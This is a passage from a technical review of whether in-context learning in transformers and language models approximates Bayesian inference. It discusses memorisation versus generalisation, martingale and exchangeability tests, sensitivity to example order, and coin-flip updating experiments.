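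The argument from the training loss implies that a well-trained network should become the memorising predictor. Raventós and colleagues found that it did with up to about 64 tasks. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards ridge regression. Training on more sequences per task brought the network closer to the memorising predictor below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, but closer to ridge regression above it, even though memorising would have given a lower training loss.

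Raventós and colleagues checked whether undertraining could explain the result by training smaller networks for four times as long. The threshold was lower for these networks, but the longer training did not change it. They also tested whether the explanation could be that a network with limited capacity stores its tasks only approximately. They replaced each training task in the memorising predictor with a small cloud of similar tasks, choosing the cloud size that worked best on new tasks. The transformer still did better on new tasks than this modified predictor. They conclude that Bayesian inference on the pretraining distribution cannot fully explain in-context learning, which is hard to dispute for this experiment.

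The departure is useful because the network learns new tasks better than the supposedly ideal predictor does. It needs surprisingly few training tasks to do this. The number required only roughly doubled each time the number of weights per task doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, while the number needed to cover the possible tasks grows exponentially.

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning through the Bayesian Prism*, ran the same regression task and found that the network can show both kinds of behaviour at different points in training. With 128 to 2,048 training tasks, its error on new tasks first fell to the level of ridge regression, then rose again as training continued, which they call forgetting. An evaluator who tested only the finished network would miss that it had once generalised better.

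They also report some of the best evidence for the Bayesian account. In one experiment, each training task was equally likely to be one of two types of ten-dimensional regression. The first weight was fixed at 3 in one type and −3 in the other, and the remaining weights took new values in each task. The exact Bayesian prediction averages the answers for the two types and shifts towards one as the examples favour it. At every number of examples, the transformer's errors and the weights implied by its predictions almost exactly matched those of the Bayesian prediction. In another experiment, networks preferred smooth curves to wiggly ones only when smooth components were more common in training, and preferred wiggly curves when wiggly components were more common. The Bayesian account predicts both results if the prior comes from training.

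### Does a mix of two Bayesians explain the exception?

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) replies that the network is a weighted mix of the memorising and the generalising predictor. The paper treats training itself as a process of weighing evidence between the two. After $N$ steps of training on $D$ tasks, the log odds on memorising are

$$\eta(N, D) = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\, \Delta L(D) \;-\; \log 2\,\big(K_M(D)^\beta - K_G^\beta\big)$$

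The first term is evidence, where $\Delta L$ is how much memorising lowers the loss on the training tasks, and its weight grows during training. The second term is a complexity penalty, where $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the compressed sizes of the two predictors' code and data. The memorising predictor must store every task, so its penalty grows with $D$. The constants $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are fitted to the network's predictions.

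On this account, the simpler generalising predictor dominates early in training, and memorising overtakes it once enough evidence has built up, which is the forgetting Panwar and colleagues saw. With many tasks, memorising requires more complexity and brings less benefit, so the switch may take longer than any training run lasts. The formula explained 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions in regression, and about as much on two other tasks. It also correctly predicted that the time before the switch would grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

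This account is more than a relabelling, because it explains why a network generalises first and memorises later, which the older account does not, and it fits 11 training runs with only three constants. But it changes what "Bayesian" means. In the original claim the prior was the distribution of training tasks, and Raventós and colleagues showed that this claim fails above the threshold. In the new claim the prior also includes a preference for simplicity, which comes from the network rather than the data. The exponent $\alpha$ also makes evidence accumulate more slowly than it would under Bayes' rule, which counts every training sequence in full. The paper reports that without this discount the formula predicts memorisation much too early.

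The formula also differs from Bayes' rule because its weights depend on the length and diversity of training but not on the prompt. Averaging two Bayesian predictors with fixed weights does not generally produce a Bayesian predictor. In the slope example, the two examples are about 15 times more probable under the generalising predictor's prior than under the memorising predictor's. A Bayesian who started with even weights on the two predictors would therefore move to 94% on the generalising one and estimate a slope of 0.42. With the weights fixed at 50%, the estimate is 0.69.

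This suggests testing the account by giving networks prompts from tasks unlike any in training and checking whether the weights shift as examples accumulate. If the weights shift, the fixed-weight formula is wrong, though a fuller Bayesian version might be right. If they don't, the formula could still be right, but the network isn't weighing the two predictors as a Bayesian would. Predictions outside the range between the two predictors would be stronger evidence against both versions. The published fits cover only sequences from the training tasks, so they don't settle this, and the paper calls testing on unfamiliar tasks a necessary next step.

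Some of the paper's own results fit the theory poorly. At a constant learning rate, some networks stopped moving towards the memorising predictor before they reached it, which the theory does not predict. In three classification settings, the formula worked only after a manual correction that multiplied the estimated size of the generalising predictor by five. If every such failure could be explained by adjusting the prior or the measure of complexity, the theory would be impossible to refute.

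The paper also claims to refute Raventós and colleagues on what happens above the threshold. In its runs with 256 and 512 tasks, networks moved closer to both predictors during training, and faster towards the memorising one. This is compatible with the original finding that networks move closer to ridge regression. The disagreement is about whether they would eventually memorise after much longer training, which neither set of experiments can settle.

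### Gradient descent, and why point predictions can't decide

A rival account is that transformers learn from a prompt by running gradient descent, the kind of procedure that trains their weights, but within a single pass and on the prompt's examples alone. Panwar and colleagues report that 2022 papers by Akyürek and colleagues and by von Oswald and colleagues showed that transformers with one or a few layers closely match gradient descent on linear regression. One attention layer learned to carry out one step, and additional layers can carry out more.

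In the slope example, gradient descent starts at zero and repeatedly moves the slope in the direction that reduces the squared error. With a step size of 0.1, its first four estimates are 0.2, 0.3, 0.35 and 0.375, and further steps approach 0.4. The fourth estimate is within 0.006 of the ridge estimate, 0.381, so it is hard to tell from the network's estimate alone whether it is doing four steps of gradient descent or Bayesian inference.

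The estimate alone can't tell us, because ridge regression is both. With a standard normal prior on $w$, the posterior is

$$p(w \mid X, y) \;\propto\; \exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j (y_j - w\cdot x_j)^2 - \frac{1}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2\Big)$$

This is a normal distribution, so its mean is also its peak. The peak is the $w$ that minimises $\sum_j (y_j - w\cdot x_j)^2 + \sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2$, which is the ridge regression estimate. Minimising the same expression by gradient descent, with no reference to a prior, would therefore give exactly the Bayesian estimate.

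The two accounts can differ in the spread of the prediction. In the slope example, the posterior has a mean of 0.381 and a standard deviation of 0.218. For a new input of 3, both methods predict an output of about 1.14. The Bayesian prediction has a standard deviation of 0.82, which includes uncertainty about the slope as well as noise. Treating the fitted slope as certain would give a standard deviation of 0.5. The networks of Raventós and Panwar produce a single number for each prediction, so their results don't measure spread.

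One of Agarwal and colleagues' tasks tests whether a transformer gets the spread of its predictions right. They divided the outputs of a three-dimensional regression into 41 bins and trained a transformer to give each bin a probability. Its KL divergence from the exact posterior predictive was about 0.05 bits, against 0.32 for a plain feedforward network. This is evidence that the transformer gets the spread roughly right. The evidence would be stronger if they had also compared the transformer with ridge regression plus a fixed amount of noise, the natural prediction if you fit a line and ignore your uncertainty about it.

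Aswadi and colleagues give a clearer example, in which two Bayesians with different priors make the same point prediction. Both see one example, with inputs (1, 1) and output 1. One has a normal prior on the two weights, and the other has a prior under which each weight is likely to be near zero. Both have a posterior mean of (0.5, 0.5), so both predict 0 for the inputs (1, −1). But the first Bayesian's predictive distribution has a single hump around 0, while the second's has two humps, near 1 and −1, because one weight is probably near 1 and the other near 0, and either could be the larger one.

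They apply the sampling method from their coin-flip experiment to regression. They supply random inputs, let the network generate the outputs, and fit a line to the completed sequence. Each run gives one sample of the regression weights. In a network trained on eight tasks, samples from an empty prompt clustered near those eight tasks, and samples after a familiar prompt matched the memorising posterior. This is better evidence than matching predictions alone, because it tests both the prior and the update.

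The method also confirmed that models move from memorising to generalising as the number of tasks grows, and that they forget at intermediate numbers. When the task was drawing coloured balls from urns, the shift with the number of tasks was visible in the recovered posteriors but not in the predictions.

However, for regression prompts unlike the training tasks, the recovered posterior matched neither the memorising nor the generalising posterior. Aswadi and colleagues offer two explanations. The network may depart from both, or the method may fail on these prompts. The method assumes that the sequences the network generates become exchangeable in the long run, which nobody has yet verified for a trained transformer. The result doesn't refute the reply by Wurgaft and colleagues either, because a mix of the two posteriors would match neither one.

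Gradient descent is best seen as a proposal about how the network computes its answer, and it conflicts with the Bayesian account only where the two give different answers. Panwar and colleagues suggest that small transformers match gradient descent because it is the best approximation to Bayesian inference their capacity allows, and they cite Akyürek's finding that larger ones move towards the Bayesian answer. Their own experiment with the two types of regression also supports the Bayesian account. Ordinary gradient descent from zero cannot use the fact that the first weight must be 3 or −3, but the transformer used that fact from the first few examples. This counts against only the simple version of gradient descent, since a more elaborate form with a learned starting point might do better.

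### What the networks compute

Work on transformers' internals is less advanced than work on their predictions. In *Implicit Statistical Inference in Transformers*, Chaudhry and Gadkari (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort points into two classes from labelled examples. The classes had different averages in one task and differed only in scatter in the other. For both tasks, the best possible rule is known from theory and compares how probable the point is under each class.

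The networks reached 78.3% accuracy on the first task, where the ideal rule scores 84.6%, and 83.0% on the second, where it scores 84.0%. These gaps overstate how far the networks are from Bayesian inference, because the ideal rule uses the true averages and spread, which a Bayesian learner would have to estimate from the examples. In the second task, the network's scores ranked the points almost perfectly (a rank correlation of 0.98) but did not increase linearly with the true log odds. When the classes lay much further from the centre than in training, the first network's correlation with the true log odds fell from 0.86 to 0.57. This looks more like an approximation tuned to familiar cases than a general rule.

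Chaudhry and Gadkari found that a partial answer to the first task was readable after the first layer, while the answer to the second appeared only at the end. They suggest that the network combines quick votes in the first task and builds up the answer in stages in the second, but acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. Agarwal and colleagues intervened more directly by training a transformer with no attention in its top two layers. Its error on the hidden Markov task was 0.0016 bits at 20 steps but 1.79 bits at 50, so attention in the late layers seems to matter for continuing the update beyond the training length. They also found that removing any one layer from the pairing network raised its error more than tenfold. This shows that the computation is spread across the layers, but not that each layer carries out a step of Bayes' rule.

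All of these networks are far smaller than language models, and their designers trained and tested them on the same kind of task. When Dalal and colleagues gave their tasks to frontier language models, the models' predictions moved in the right direction as evidence accumulated, but their errors were about 55 times as large as those of the small purpose-built transformer. The researchers call this figure only a rough guide because they had few samples and could see only the five most probable tokens at each step.

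## Do large language models break rules that a Bayesian learner must obey?

Nobody can write down a large language model's prior, so researchers can't compare its predictions with an exact posterior, as they do for small networks trained on known tasks. They can still test rules that a Bayesian learner must obey whatever its prior. If the examples are independent draws, the learner's predictions must not depend on the order of the examples and must satisfy the martingale property. Large language models break both rules, but researchers disagree about whether the violations are large enough to matter.

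### Invented data should teach nothing

A Bayesian with a uniform prior who has seen 7 heads in 10 flips predicts heads with probability 8/12, or 2/3. Suppose this person draws the next flip from their own prediction and treats it as data. The invented flip is heads with probability 2/3, which raises the prediction to 9/13, and tails with probability 1/3, which lowers it to 8/13. The average new prediction is 2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 2/3, the same as before. The prediction doesn't change on average because the invented flip contains no information about the coin.

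Falck and colleagues define the martingale property for any number of invented observations. If $p$ is the model's own distribution and $z_{1:n}$ are the data so far, then for every $n$, $k$ and $z$,

$$p(Z_{n+1}=z \mid z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k}=z \mid z_{1:n})$$

The left side is the prediction for the next observation. The right side is the prediction for the observation $k$ steps ahead, averaged over everything the model might generate in between.

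Exchangeability implies this almost immediately. If $p$ gives every reordering of a sequence the same probability, then swapping positions $n+1$ and $n+k$ changes nothing, so

$$p(z_{1:n},\, Z_{n+1}=z) = p(z_{1:n},\, Z_{n+k}=z)$$

Dividing both sides by $p(z_{1:n})$ gives the martingale property.

A predictor can have the martingale property and still depend on the order of the examples. Suppose a predictor of coin flips starts at 0.5 and moves a tenth of the way towards 1 after each head, and a tenth of the way towards 0 after each tail. If it samples the next flip from its own prediction, its prediction stays the same on average, so it has the martingale property. But it predicts 0.495 after heads then tails, and 0.505 after tails then heads. A model that overweights recent examples in this way would pass every martingale test, so shuffling the examples can reveal a violation that those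 tests miss.

Falck and colleagues give the example of a company that is halfway through a drug trial of 100 patients and has a language model generate data for the remaining 50, many times over, to forecast whether the trial will succeed. If generating this data shifts the model's average prediction, which they call "introspective hallucination", the forecast depends partly on how much data the model generated. Such a shift would also make it hard to interpret the method that Aswadi and colleagues used to recover posteriors from generated sequences, because the sequences would drift away from the belief they are meant to reveal.

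Small errors can build up in such sequences. Suppose a predictor follows the add-one rule but always adds 0.02 to the probability of heads. After 7 heads in 10 flips it predicts 0.687, which is hard to distinguish from the 0.667 that the rule gives. When it then generates its own flips, the extra heads count as evidence for more heads, so its average prediction rises to 0.693 after 5 flips, 0.706 after 20 and 0.731 after 100. Longer runs are therefore a more sensitive test.

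### Coins, measurements and an invented disease

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2 and Mistral (open models with 7 billion weights each), two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They used three kinds of data:

- coin flips, with a probability of heads of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7
- numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of −1, 0 or 1
- patient records for an invented disease, each stating whether the patient had a fever and whether the patient had the disease, which was true of 70% of patients with a fever and 30% of those without

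Each prompt stated that the data were independent draws. In the coin and number experiments, the prompt also named the type of distribution, so the model only had to estimate the unknown parameter. These prompts contained $n$ = 20, 50 or 100 observations, and the model then generated $m$ more, where $m$ was either $n/2$ or $2n$. The researchers usually repeated this 200 times, shuffling the observations each time.

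A drift statistic compares the first half of each generated run with the second:

$$T_1 = \frac{2}{Jm}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}\Big(g\big(z^{(j)}_{n+i}\big) - g\big(z^{(j)}_{n+i+m/2}\big)\Big)$$

Here $J$ is the number of runs, and $g$ is either the value itself or its square. For coin flips, $T_1$ is just the share of heads in the first half minus the share in the second. A correlation statistic checks whether a generated value is more closely tied to its immediate successor than to a value $k$ places later:

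$$T_2 = \frac{1}{Jm}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\sum_{i=1}^{m-k-1}\big(z^{(j)}_{n+i+1} - z^{(j)}_{n+i+k}\big)\, z^{(j)}_{n+i}$$

Both should be zero on average. To allow for chance, Falck and colleagues generated the same number of runs from a Bayesian learner with a vague prior, and counted a model as failing if its result fell outside the range covering 95% of the learner's results. The choice of prior made little difference. With 50 flips, replacing Beta(1,1) with Beta(1,11) moved the limits by about 0.0001, so a clear failure is evidence against a Bayesian learner with almost any sensible prior.

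Their other statistic, $T_3$, measures uncertainty. They estimated the parameter from each generated run and took the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the estimates. For a Bayesian learner, this spread shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so four times as many observations should halve it.

Most models passed the coin-flip test when they were given 50 flips and generated 25. The main exception was GPT-4, which failed for two of the three coins. Failures were more common when the models generated 100 flips. In an extra experiment, Llama 2 and Mistral were given 100 flips and generated 1,000, and the share of 1s kept rising, much as it does for the predictor with the extra 0.02.

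The other data produced failures even in short runs. With a true mean of −1, 100 observed numbers and 50 generated ones, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed, though models often passed when the mean was 0. GPT-3.5 instead generated numbers with a variance of 0.71, although the prompt said the variance was 1. No prior over the mean can explain this, because uncertainty about the mean adds to the noise, so a Bayesian's predictions must have a variance above 1. Each number also takes several tokens, which makes this task harder than the coin task.

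GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed the test on the invented disease. This experiment used only short runs, but it is the one most like a judge prompt because each record pairs a short description with a Yes or No label.

The uncertainty of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly with the number of coin flips than a Bayesian learner's would. The larger GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the Bayesian rate. GPT-3.5 was too certain after a few flips and too uncertain after many, and an unusual prior can't explain both errors. To be that certain after a few flips, a Bayesian learner would need a strong prior concentrated near the true value, and that prior would also keep its uncertainty low after many flips.

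Falck and colleagues conclude that the results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. They are right that the models aren't exactly Bayesian, but it is less clear how far from Bayesian they were, because the tests show that a deviation is larger than chance would produce but don't measure how much it worsens predictions. Long runs are also a harsh test of an approximate learner. If a model has a 1% chance of a lapse at each step, 63% of its 100-flip runs will contain at least one. Falck and colleagues make this argument too, which is why they concentrated on fairly short runs and removed outlying ones. However, occasional lapses don't obviously explain a steady drift towards 1s.

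GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the only instruction-tuned models tested, generally did worst. This fits Sorensen and colleagues' later finding that instruction tuning weakens updating on examples, although two models are too few to separate the effect of tuning from that of other differences. After Falck and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller GPT-3 on coin sequences and on disease records, it followed the martingale property more closely but still failed some of the tests.

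### Have newer models been any better?

These models are old, and nobody appears to have repeated the same tests on models released in 2025 or 2026. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest substitute, though it uses a different task. Kim, Lee and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with the earlier answers left in the prompt. Because the question has only a few possible answers, they could read the models' exact probabilities at each step instead of estimating them from samples.

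In Kim and colleagues' main example, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Falck and colleagues saw the reverse on coin flips, where models passed at first and drifted later. One likely reason is that Falck's prompts started with at least 20 observations, while Kim's started with none, so each early answer in Kim's prompts made up a large part of the evidence.

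Kim and colleagues interpret the settled probabilities as a coherent belief that the model can't express immediately. Their accuracy figures make this doubtful, because the probabilities can settle on wrong answers. Asked directly, Llama answered 78.0% of questions correctly on CommonsenseQA, a benchmark of everyday knowledge. When the researchers took its answers from the long runs instead, accuracy fell to 50.0%. Adding five answers to the prompt, each drawn independently from the model beforehand, reduced the drift and brought accuracy back to 78.0%. Kim and colleagues also note that a stable average is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property, and that reducing violations didn't always improve calibration.

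Two other recent papers bear on the question less directly. *Martingale Score* tests whether a model's initial opinion predicts how that opinion changes during reasoning, so it doesn't address learning from examples. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, roughly matched a uniform distribution over the digits 0 to 9 when it could see all its earlier draws, but failed when it drew each digit independently or saw only the last one. Seeing all the earlier draws also helped with a normal distribution, but the results still didn't match it. This isn't a martingale test either, but it suggests that the trouble with normal distributions persists in models newer than those Falck tested. And if a model needs to see its earlier draws to get the proportions right, those draws probably aren't independent.

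### Shuffling the examples

Researchers knew about order effects before anyone tested the martingale property. According to Falck and colleagues, *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (Lu, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) found that the order of the examples could move text classification from state-of-the-art performance to random guessing. In the same year, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues found that order made differences of tens of percentage points in GPT-3's performance.

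Example order affects the accuracy of current models much less. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on classification, mathematics and general-knowledge questions. For each task, they drew 10 sets of examples and put each set in 10 random orders. The standard deviation of accuracy averaged 2.0 percentage points when only the order changed and 2.3 points when the examples changed. For GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5 family, order mattered slightly more than the choice of examples (2.3 points against 2.0). It mattered less than the choice of examples for Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights, the largest open model in the study (1.6 against 2.6).

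The comparison is striking because a Bayesian learner should respond to new examples but not to a new order. But it doesn't show that order and content affect a model's predictions equally. All the example sets for a task came from the same dataset and taught the same thing, so even an ideal learner's predictions would change little from one set to another. Li and colleagues also didn't test a full-size frontier model.

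Accuracy can hide order effects as well. A judge that is right on 80% of items under each of two orders could still give different verdicts on up to 40% of the items. To find out whether order matters, an evaluator should compare verdicts item by item.

It's hard to see what useful information the models could get from the order of the examples in these datasets, because the orders were random. Li and colleagues also found that the best order for one mathematics dataset did no better than a random order on another. If the models were responding to something sensible, such as easy examples coming first, we might expect good orders to transfer.

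The effect of example order also depends on the task. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) reports that earlier studies found order matters less on non-reasoning tasks as the number of examples grows. In its own experiments with examples that contained worked reasoning, accuracy varied more between orders as examples were added. If an evaluator includes written rationales in a judge's examples, adding more examples may therefore not make the judge less sensitive to their order.

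Work on the internals of smaller models suggests how order effects can partly cancel. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studied three pretrained models with 3 to 4 billion weights as they sorted sentences into two classes with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar". Some attention heads, the parallel units that make up each attention layer, copied the labels of examples whose class matched the new sentence. About two dozen other heads lowered the probability of whichever label had appeared last. Disabling these heads biased the models towards the most recent label.

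These models seem to have learned to correct for recency, so when their predictions don't depend on which example comes last, it is because two opposing tendencies cancel out. They aren't guaranteed to cancel out in any particular prompt.

### Where order effects come from

Attention by itself treats its input as an unordered set. The positional information that Müller and colleagues removed from their networks comes from position encodings, numerical signals that mark each token's position. Chlon and colleagues tested whether these encodings cause order effects by changing them inside Qwen2.5-7B without retraining the model. They gave every example in the prompt the same position numbers, so the encodings still marked token order within each example but not the order of the examples. On coin-type predictions from 16 examples, the variance across example orders fell about 21-fold.

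Removing position information also made predictions slightly worse, raising log loss by 0.029 bits. In a control task where the first example determined what the rest meant, it raised the loss from 0.18 to 0.95 bits. So the change removes most of the unwanted sensitivity to order, but it also removes the sensitivity needed for some prompts.

Chlon and colleagues also trained small transformers on coin flips with four types of position encoding and with none. The network without an encoding gave the same prediction for every order of the flips, to within rounding error. They conclude that failures of exchangeability come from the encoding, not the architecture. That conclusion is too strong, because they designed these networks to pool all positions equally, so without an encoding their predictions cannot depend on order. In an ordinary language model, each position can draw only on earlier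 ones, so order can affect predictions even without an encoding. The experiment on Qwen is better evidence, and some variance remained there.

### What order costs in log loss

Chlon and colleagues accept that order effects rule out exact Bayesian prediction, and ask how much log loss they add. Let $b$ be the Bayesian's prediction, $q^g$ the model's prediction when the examples are in order $g$, and $\bar q$ the average of the model's predictions over all orders. The model's average divergence from the Bayesian is

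$$\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q^g) = \mathbb{E}_g \sum_y b(y)\log_2\frac{b(y)}{q^g(y)}$$

Adding and subtracting $\log_2 \bar q(y)$ inside the sum splits it into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_g\,\mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,q^g) = \mathrm{KL}(b\,\|\,\bar q) \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y b(y)\Big[\log_2 \bar q(y) - \mathbb{E}_g \log_2 q^g(y)\Big]}_{J}$$

The term $J$ is the extra loss from using one arbitrary order instead of averaging over orders. It is never negative, because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. It is zero if order makes no difference.

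For example, suppose the Bayesian gives heads a probability of 0.667, and the model gives 0.55 under one order of the flips and 0.75 under the other. The model's divergences from the Bayesian are 0.041 and 0.025 bits, with an average of 0.033. The model's averaged prediction is 0.65, which diverges from the Bayesian's by 0.001 bits. The other 0.032 bits are $J$, so nearly all of this model's error comes from its sensitivity to order.

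Real models show something similar on coin flips. After 256 flips, the divergence from the Bayesian learner was 0.020 bits per flip for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 for Qwen2.5-14B. When Chlon and colleagues averaged each model's predictions over different orders of the flips, the divergence fell to about 0.002 and 0.001. They computed the averaged figures with the two distributions in the formula swapped, which matters little when the distributions are this close. Most of the small divergence therefore seems to come from the order of the flips.

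Only short sequences can distinguish Bayesian prediction from maximum likelihood, which predicts with whatever parameter fits the data best (for coin flips, the raw frequency). After four flips, the gap in favour of Bayesian prediction was about the same for the larger model (0.147 bits) as for the smaller one (0.134 bits). With four possible symbols and one example, the gap was over 3 bits.

Maximum likelihood is an easy baseline to beat here, though. It assigns zero probability to any outcome that hasn't yet appeared, and about half of the four-flip sequences were missing one outcome. Even after Chlon and colleagues raised the zeros slightly, most of the gap probably comes from those cases. The comparison shows that the models hedge when data are scarce, but it provides little evidence about whether they hedge by the right amount.

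Their regression experiment is a better test, because the maximum-likelihood and Bayesian methods both give sensible predictions. Qwen2.5-7B was given pairs of digits related by a noisy straight line and had to predict the next one. The maximum-likelihood method fits a line and treats it as certain, whereas the Bayesian method also allows for uncertainty about the line. With four examples, the model's predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones in 95% of prompts, by 0.65 bits on average. But they still differed from the Bayesian predictions by 0.77 bits, and by 0.47 bits with 16 examples, which few people would call approximately Bayesian.

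Chlon and colleagues also measured order effects on more practical tasks. Nobody knows the Bayesian answer for these tasks, but the drop in loss from averaging over orders still measures how much order effects add to the loss. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, averaging over 16 orders of eight examples reduced Qwen2.5-7B's loss by only 0.003 bits. Of the 359 questions the model got wrong after averaging, it had got 319 wrong under every order.

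Averaging saved more when the prompt contained a set of evidence passages in no meaningful order. Across 3,059 factual questions with 3 to 60 passages each, it saved 0.150 bits per token for Qwen2.5-7B, more than seven times the model's total error on coin flips. For Llama-3.1-8B, an open model of similar size, it saved only 0.014 bits per token. Because these results differ tenfold, neither is a good guide to how much averaging would help another model.

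### How much the reply settles

The reply shows that a model can break exchangeability and still be close to Bayesian. The decomposition is correct, and the effect of order on coin flips is small. But the evidence that the models' predictions are close to a Bayesian's comes from simple data and mainly from one family of models, Qwen2.5, with some tests on Llama 3.1. On MMLU and the evidence passages, the experiments measure only $J$. A low $J$ doesn't show that a model learned from its examples, because a judge that ignored them entirely would have a $J$ of zero.

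Predictions can also differ widely between orders even when the average loss is small. Chlon and colleagues prove that, for two random orders, the average squared difference between the predicted probabilities of heads is at most twice the average KL divergence in natural-log units. This bound allows a typical difference of up to 17 percentage points for the 7-billion-weight model, whose divergence is 0.020 bits, and up to 12 for the larger model, whose divergence is 0.011 bits. The actual differences may be well below these limits, but a shift of that size could change a judge's verdict on a close item.

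The first version of the paper, from July 2025, made much bolder claims. Torrielli (2025), in *"Bayesian in expectation" is not a theorem (yet)*, argued that its mathematics did not support them. The central identity equated the average length of the shortest program that outputs the data, given their order, with the average length without the order plus a term for shared information. Torrielli objected that this mixes two incompatible measures of information and has the wrong sign, since knowing the order should make the data easier to describe. The heavily revised version drops the identity and uses the decomposition above, which needs only ordinary probabilities.

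Torrielli also objected that the first version asserted without proof that violations shrink in proportion to $\log n / n$. The rewrite gives only a simplified calculation of how position encodings might produce order effects, and states that this is not a theorem about transformers.

Another objection was that the first version's bound on the number of bits needed to learn a coin's bias was far too loose. Torrielli's figure is too low, because it assumes that the share of heads is known in advance. Encoding that share adds about $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 n$ bits, which is still far below the original bound. The rewrite uses a standard result of that order.

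The rewrite does not answer the objection about the martingale property. Torrielli pointed out that the first version's experiments compared the probability of one observed token in two successive contexts, which doesn't test the property. The rewrite removes that comparison but doesn't replace it with a martingale test. Its decomposition deals with the order of the examples in the prompt, whereas Falck and colleagues found drift in data that models generate themselves, and had already shuffled the examples between runs. A small effect of order doesn't rule out that drift. For example, the add-one predictor with the extra 0.02 drifts even though its predictions don't depend on the order of the flips.

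## Do large language models weigh evidence as Bayes' rule requires?

Shuffling tests and martingale tests check whether a model's predictions are consistent with one another, not whether a piece of evidence changes them by the right amount. A predictor that always gives heads a probability of 0.5 passes all of these tests because it never learns anything. Studies that measure the size of the updates have reached opposite main conclusions. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how prompts present the evidence and how researchers measure the model's belief.

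### Updating on coin flips

*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known favourable result. They gave open models a series of coin flips written as ordinary text, then measured the probabilities the models assigned to "heads" and "tails" for the next flip. The models included Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2, with and without instruction tuning, and the Pythia family, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

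With no flips in the prompt, every model favoured heads. Gupta and colleagues then added a sentence stating how often the coin lands heads. A Bayesian who believed the sentence would give heads that probability. The pretrained models mostly kept giving heads a probability of about 60–80%, whatever the stated figure. Instruction-tuned models did somewhat better, mainly when the figure was 0% or 100%. Actual flips had more effect than the statement. Three flips significantly improved the predictions, although even 100 didn't bring them all the way to the true bias. Larger Pythia models learned no better from the flips than smaller ones.

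Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models' updates broadly follow Bayes' rule and that most of the error comes from poor priors. This is possible in principle, because the effect of a bad prior fades slowly. Someone who starts with a Beta(7,3) prior, which gives a 70% expectation of heads, and then sees 20 heads in 100 flips will predict 27/110, or about 24.5%, which is still 4.5 points above the observed 20%.

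Their own closer look at the updates is less favourable. They used a coin that landed heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% of the time for the next 50, and fitted each model's predictions with a Bayesian rule that discounts older flips:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \gamma\alpha + \mathbf{1}[\text{heads}], \qquad \beta \leftarrow \gamma\beta + \mathbf{1}[\text{tails}], \qquad p(\text{heads next}) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

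With $\gamma = 1$ this is the ordinary update, which counts every flip equally. The best-fitting values for eight models ran from 0.31 to 0.91. This is a severe discount, although Gupta and colleagues call it slight. The weights of all past flips add up to at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is equivalent to about 11 flips at 0.91 and fewer than two at 0.31. After 7 heads followed by 3 tails, the ordinary rule with a uniform prior gives heads a probability of 0.667. The rule fitted to the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B ($\gamma = 0.88$) gives 0.55, and the rule fitted to its instruction-tuned version ($\gamma = 0.47$) gives 0.10.

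The coin changed in this experiment, so some discounting of earlier flips is reasonable. But a memory of two flips makes sense only if the coin changes almost constantly, and the prompt gave no indication of that. The study therefore shows that examples move the models' predictions in the right direction, but not that the models give each example the right weight.

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with a coin whose bias stayed fixed for 100 flips. They compared the predictions of seven instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 70 billion weights, to those of a Bayesian with a uniform prior. The smaller models' predictions often stayed too close to one half, while the larger models' predictions often moved too far towards 0 or 1. A bad prior can't easily explain the larger models' error, because after 100 flips with about 25% heads, any prior that gives a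 reasonable probability to biases near 25% leads to a prediction near 0.25. Training is a more plausible cause, since rewarding correct answers encourages a model to name the more likely side rather than report its probability.

Samanta and colleagues also asked models to work out which of four types of film viewer had produced a series of ratings, and then to predict that viewer's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but this didn't reliably improve their predictions. A model can therefore draw the right conclusion from the evidence but fail to apply that conclusion when making a prediction.

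### Beliefs stated in words

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) are much more critical in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, concluding that language models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context. They first checked whether models' stated probabilities obey the basic rules of probability. Gemini 2.5 Pro put the chance of China blockading or quarantining Taiwan before September 2026 at 35% and, in a separate conversation, put the chance of China not doing so at 88%. Anyone who bought a bet on each outcome at those prices would pay 1.23 for a guaranteed return of 1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and one exists whenever someone's probabilities are incoherent.

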